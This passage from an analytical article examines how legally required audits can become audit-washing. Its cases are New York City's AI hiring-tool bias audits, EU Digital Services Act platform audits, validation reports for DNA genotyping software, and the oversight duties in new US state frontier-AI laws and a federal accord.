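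Some audits provided almost no information about real applicants. The law lets an auditor use test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them the ratios come out close to 1 however biased the tool is. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so the audit on a company's website may include little or none of its own hiring data. Cen and Alur note that employers can also leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission.

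The city did little to catch any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

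The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published an audit, so neither review could have caught an employer that had not published one.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, cited its limited resources, and declined to set up a process for finding violators that does not depend on complaints. Applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know an employer is using, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm sells these audits and benefits if employers expect it too.

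No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which removes the software's bias but leaves any bias the recruiters have.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet its obligations. Some obligations are simple, such as having a contact point for authorities, but others are very broad. Platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, for example to public health or political debate, including through the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

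Nineteen services published their first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) at the end of 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The second round, a year later, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the results.

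| Auditors' opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Nineteen of the 23 services still got a negative opinion overall, because a few failures can be enough to cause one. Platforms did worst at promptly telling people what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of the reports were negative on that duty. So the auditors did not simply approve whatever they saw, and their findings on narrow duties like this one are useful.

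KPMG, itself one of the auditors, calls the change between the rounds a steady improvement. But the percentages leave out every duty on which an auditor gave no opinion, and the case of X, formerly Twitter, shows how much this can matter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, advertising and moderation contributed to systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks and then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty that the European Commission was investigating. In the second round, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty.

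A hypothetical platform fails 15 of its 100 duties. If its next auditor declines to judge ten of those 15, the share of negative findings falls from 15% to about 6% (5 of 90), even though the platform's conduct has not changed.

Auditors who withhold an opinion argue that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to withhold an opinion. EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, even though it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Auditors can reach conclusions during a Commission investigation, as FTI did about X. X could choose its replacement auditor, which is a problem even though changing auditors is not suspicious in itself and some other EU rules require it.

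Holznagel's more basic criticism is of the standard EY audited against. EY's agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on what the law means, so EY mostly copied the text of each provision and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook interprets "frequently" as seven or more infringements in a year, and the seventh leads to a 24-hour block. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook acts after the seventh infringement, but won't assess whether the threshold is too high.

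The audits were weakest on the algorithms themselves. EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did compare the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender with the public description of its main parameters, and found that they matched. This does not show whether the recommender steers teenagers towards harmful videos, which is closer to what lawmakers were worried about.

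Other reviews reached similar conclusions. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on their duty to let influencers declare paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the audit reports on the first 19 services and found significant problems with how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

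The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for unclear advertising data and a misleading verification badge, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But the Commission bases its fines on its own investigations, so the fine is weak evidence that the audits work.

### A standard that weak audits can meet

Crime laboratories often have to analyse mixtures of several people's DNA. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how much more probable the evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person had. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples whose contributors are known. Since 2020 an American standard, ASB 018, has set requirements for these tests, which should result in limits on the software's use. A laboratory might find, for example, that the software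 works on mixtures of up to three people and should not be used on larger ones.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five test reports from four laboratories with the standard. They treat the tests as audits, although the laboratories were checking software they intended to use themselves. They found that all five reports could count as compliant if each requirement was read as leniently as possible. None of the reports restricted the kinds of sample the laboratory could use the software on.

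The tests had revealed reasons for restrictions. An analyst must enter the number of people who contributed to a DNA mixture before the software can analyze it. In New York City's 2021 report, analysts underestimated this number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some real contributors. The laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them, but did not test this. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case.

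Maryland's laboratory reported that the software wrongly pointed to a non-contributor in up to 1.3% of comparisons and missed a real contributor in up to 16%. The laboratory described this performance as "expected", but it had not set maximum acceptable error rates beforehand, so no result could have counted as a failure.

The wording of the standard allowed all this. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and, under a separate requirement, evaluate what analysts enter. It can therefore measure accuracy using the correct number of contributors and separately check that entering a wrong number changes the result. This meets both requirements without measuring how often an analyst's wrong guess leads to a wrong answer. The test samples must also represent the range the laboratory plans to analyse, but the laboratory does not have to write that range down. The standard uses the term "limitations"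 without defining it or requiring anyone to list them.

Judges rely on these reports. Federal courts have excluded DNA results because a sample fell outside the range a laboratory had tested. Another court counted compliance with the standard in the software's favour. A laboratory that sets a narrow limit may therefore have evidence excluded that a court would admit if the limit were vaguer.

The five reports are a small sample, since they all test STRmix, which 91 American laboratories use. Three of them also predate the standard, and only the Maryland report contains a claim of compliance. An official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. Two members of the team often testify as expert witnesses in such cases, so they are not neutral. The study is good evidence of what the standard permits, but not of how often laboratories take advantage of it.

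Laboratories handle different cases, which is a fair argument for flexible wording. Jin and colleagues answer that a standard can let each laboratory choose its own threshold, as long as the laboratory writes it down specifically enough that a test could prove it wrong.

### When a required audit turns into audit-washing

A weak audit becomes audit-washing when someone uses it to make a system look sound. Anyone who reads EY's disclaimer about YouTube's algorithms will know not to treat the audit as approval of them. In New York, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. The legal duty to audit makes such claims more believable, because people assume that an audit required by law was serious.

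The three cases suggest that a required audit is likely to achieve little when the audited organisation can influence what counts as passing. Facebook supplied the definition of "frequently", and the Maryland laboratory called its error rates expected after it had seen them. Letting organisations decide whether they need an audit is just as harmful. A New York employer with a biased tool can avoid an audit by declaring the tool a minor factor in hiring, so the published audits will come disproportionately from employers whose tools show little bias.

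Gaps in the results are the next danger if they carry no penalty. Applicants of unknown race, duties under investigation and difficult DNA mixtures all dropped out of the results, which made the remaining results look better. Even when nobody is to blame for a gap, the auditor should report what the result would be if the missing part were as unfavourable as possible. Gerchick and colleagues did this from public documents, so an auditor with the full data should be able to do it too.

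Incentives probably matter more than any of these. A New York employer takes a greater legal risk by publishing a bad ratio than by publishing nothing, and a laboratory that admits a limit may lose evidence in court. As long as disclosure is riskier than silence, better instructions to auditors will not help much. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbour, which would protect employers from being sued over what they disclose, could change this in New York. But people harmed by a tool could then lose their best evidence. A heavier fine for publishing nothing would avoid that problem, but only if someone competent looked for violations.

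Defenders of these laws can reply, with some justification, that a weak duty is still a start and that lawmakers can tighten it once they see how it fails. The 116 audits would not exist without Local Law 144, and nobody outside Facebook would know about the seven infringements without the DSA. Wright and colleagues are harsh about Local Law 144, but they also think it makes some employers stop, measure their tools and ask whether they need them.

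The EU has already tightened the DSA's duty to protect minors. The law requires platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which gives an auditor almost nothing to test. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which asking users to state their own age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor can now ask a platform that relies on self-declared ages to justify doing so.

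The DNA standard shows that this does not happen automatically. Four of the five reports show no sign that the standard changed anything, and it may have made old practices look more respectable. The defence seems convincing when the reports are public, so that outsiders can find the faults, and when some authority is able and willing to act on them. The EU meets both conditions to some degree. New York City has no central collection of audits, and its enforcement department has declined to look for violators. A weak rule also leaves applicants poorly protected while they wait for a better one.

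### New duties on frontier AI developers

The newest rules apply to companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, and the federal government has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

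| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | Outside auditor | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
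| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit | Required | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form internal safety teams and meet minimum standards for internal controls | Promised | Auditors by 31 December 2026, standards due by 31 January 2027 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine one up to $1 million per violation. Either sum is small for a company that spends billions on computing. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

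New York State has avoided New York City's worst mistake by using a developer's revenue to decide whether the RAISE Act applies. A company cannot escape the law by arguing that its customers do not rely much on the model. The state has also opened a register for these developers, so officials can compare it with the companies known to sell such models and ask why one is missing. However, the revenue threshold may exclude a small company with a dangerous model.

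Incident reports address another of the city's failures, its reliance on complaints from people who cannot see what is happening. A developer usually learns of a serious incident long before outsiders do. But it also makes the initial decision about whether the incident is serious enough to report, and may be tempted to decide that it is not. California's whistleblower protection helps because an engineer who disagrees can go to the authorities.

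But the California and New York laws share the central weakness of the DSA audits. The developer writes the safety framework, so it strongly influences the standard that others will hold it to. A promise to "address" a risk is easier to keep than a promise not to release a model that fails a named test, as the DNA laboratories found. Publication lets critics point out vague promises but does not show whether the company kept the precise ones, and neither state requires an independent auditor to check.

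Illinois fills that gap from 2028. Its audits will be much more useful if the auditor can criticise the company's framework as well as check that the company followed it. An auditor who can only check compliance would be in the same position as EY was with Facebook, and could accurately report that a company had kept all its promises even if they required little of it. Who selects the auditor will matter too, since X was able to replace a critical firm with one that withheld its opinion.

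The accord brings in outside auditors sooner than any of the state laws. It names six companies, so none of them can claim that it does not apply to them, but other developers have promised nothing. The companies also hire their own auditors, and they must do so a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor who starts in January will have to work without those standards or use the company's own, much as the first DSA auditors did. The early reports will deserve little weight unless they state which standard the auditor used, who wrote it, and what result would have counted as a failure.
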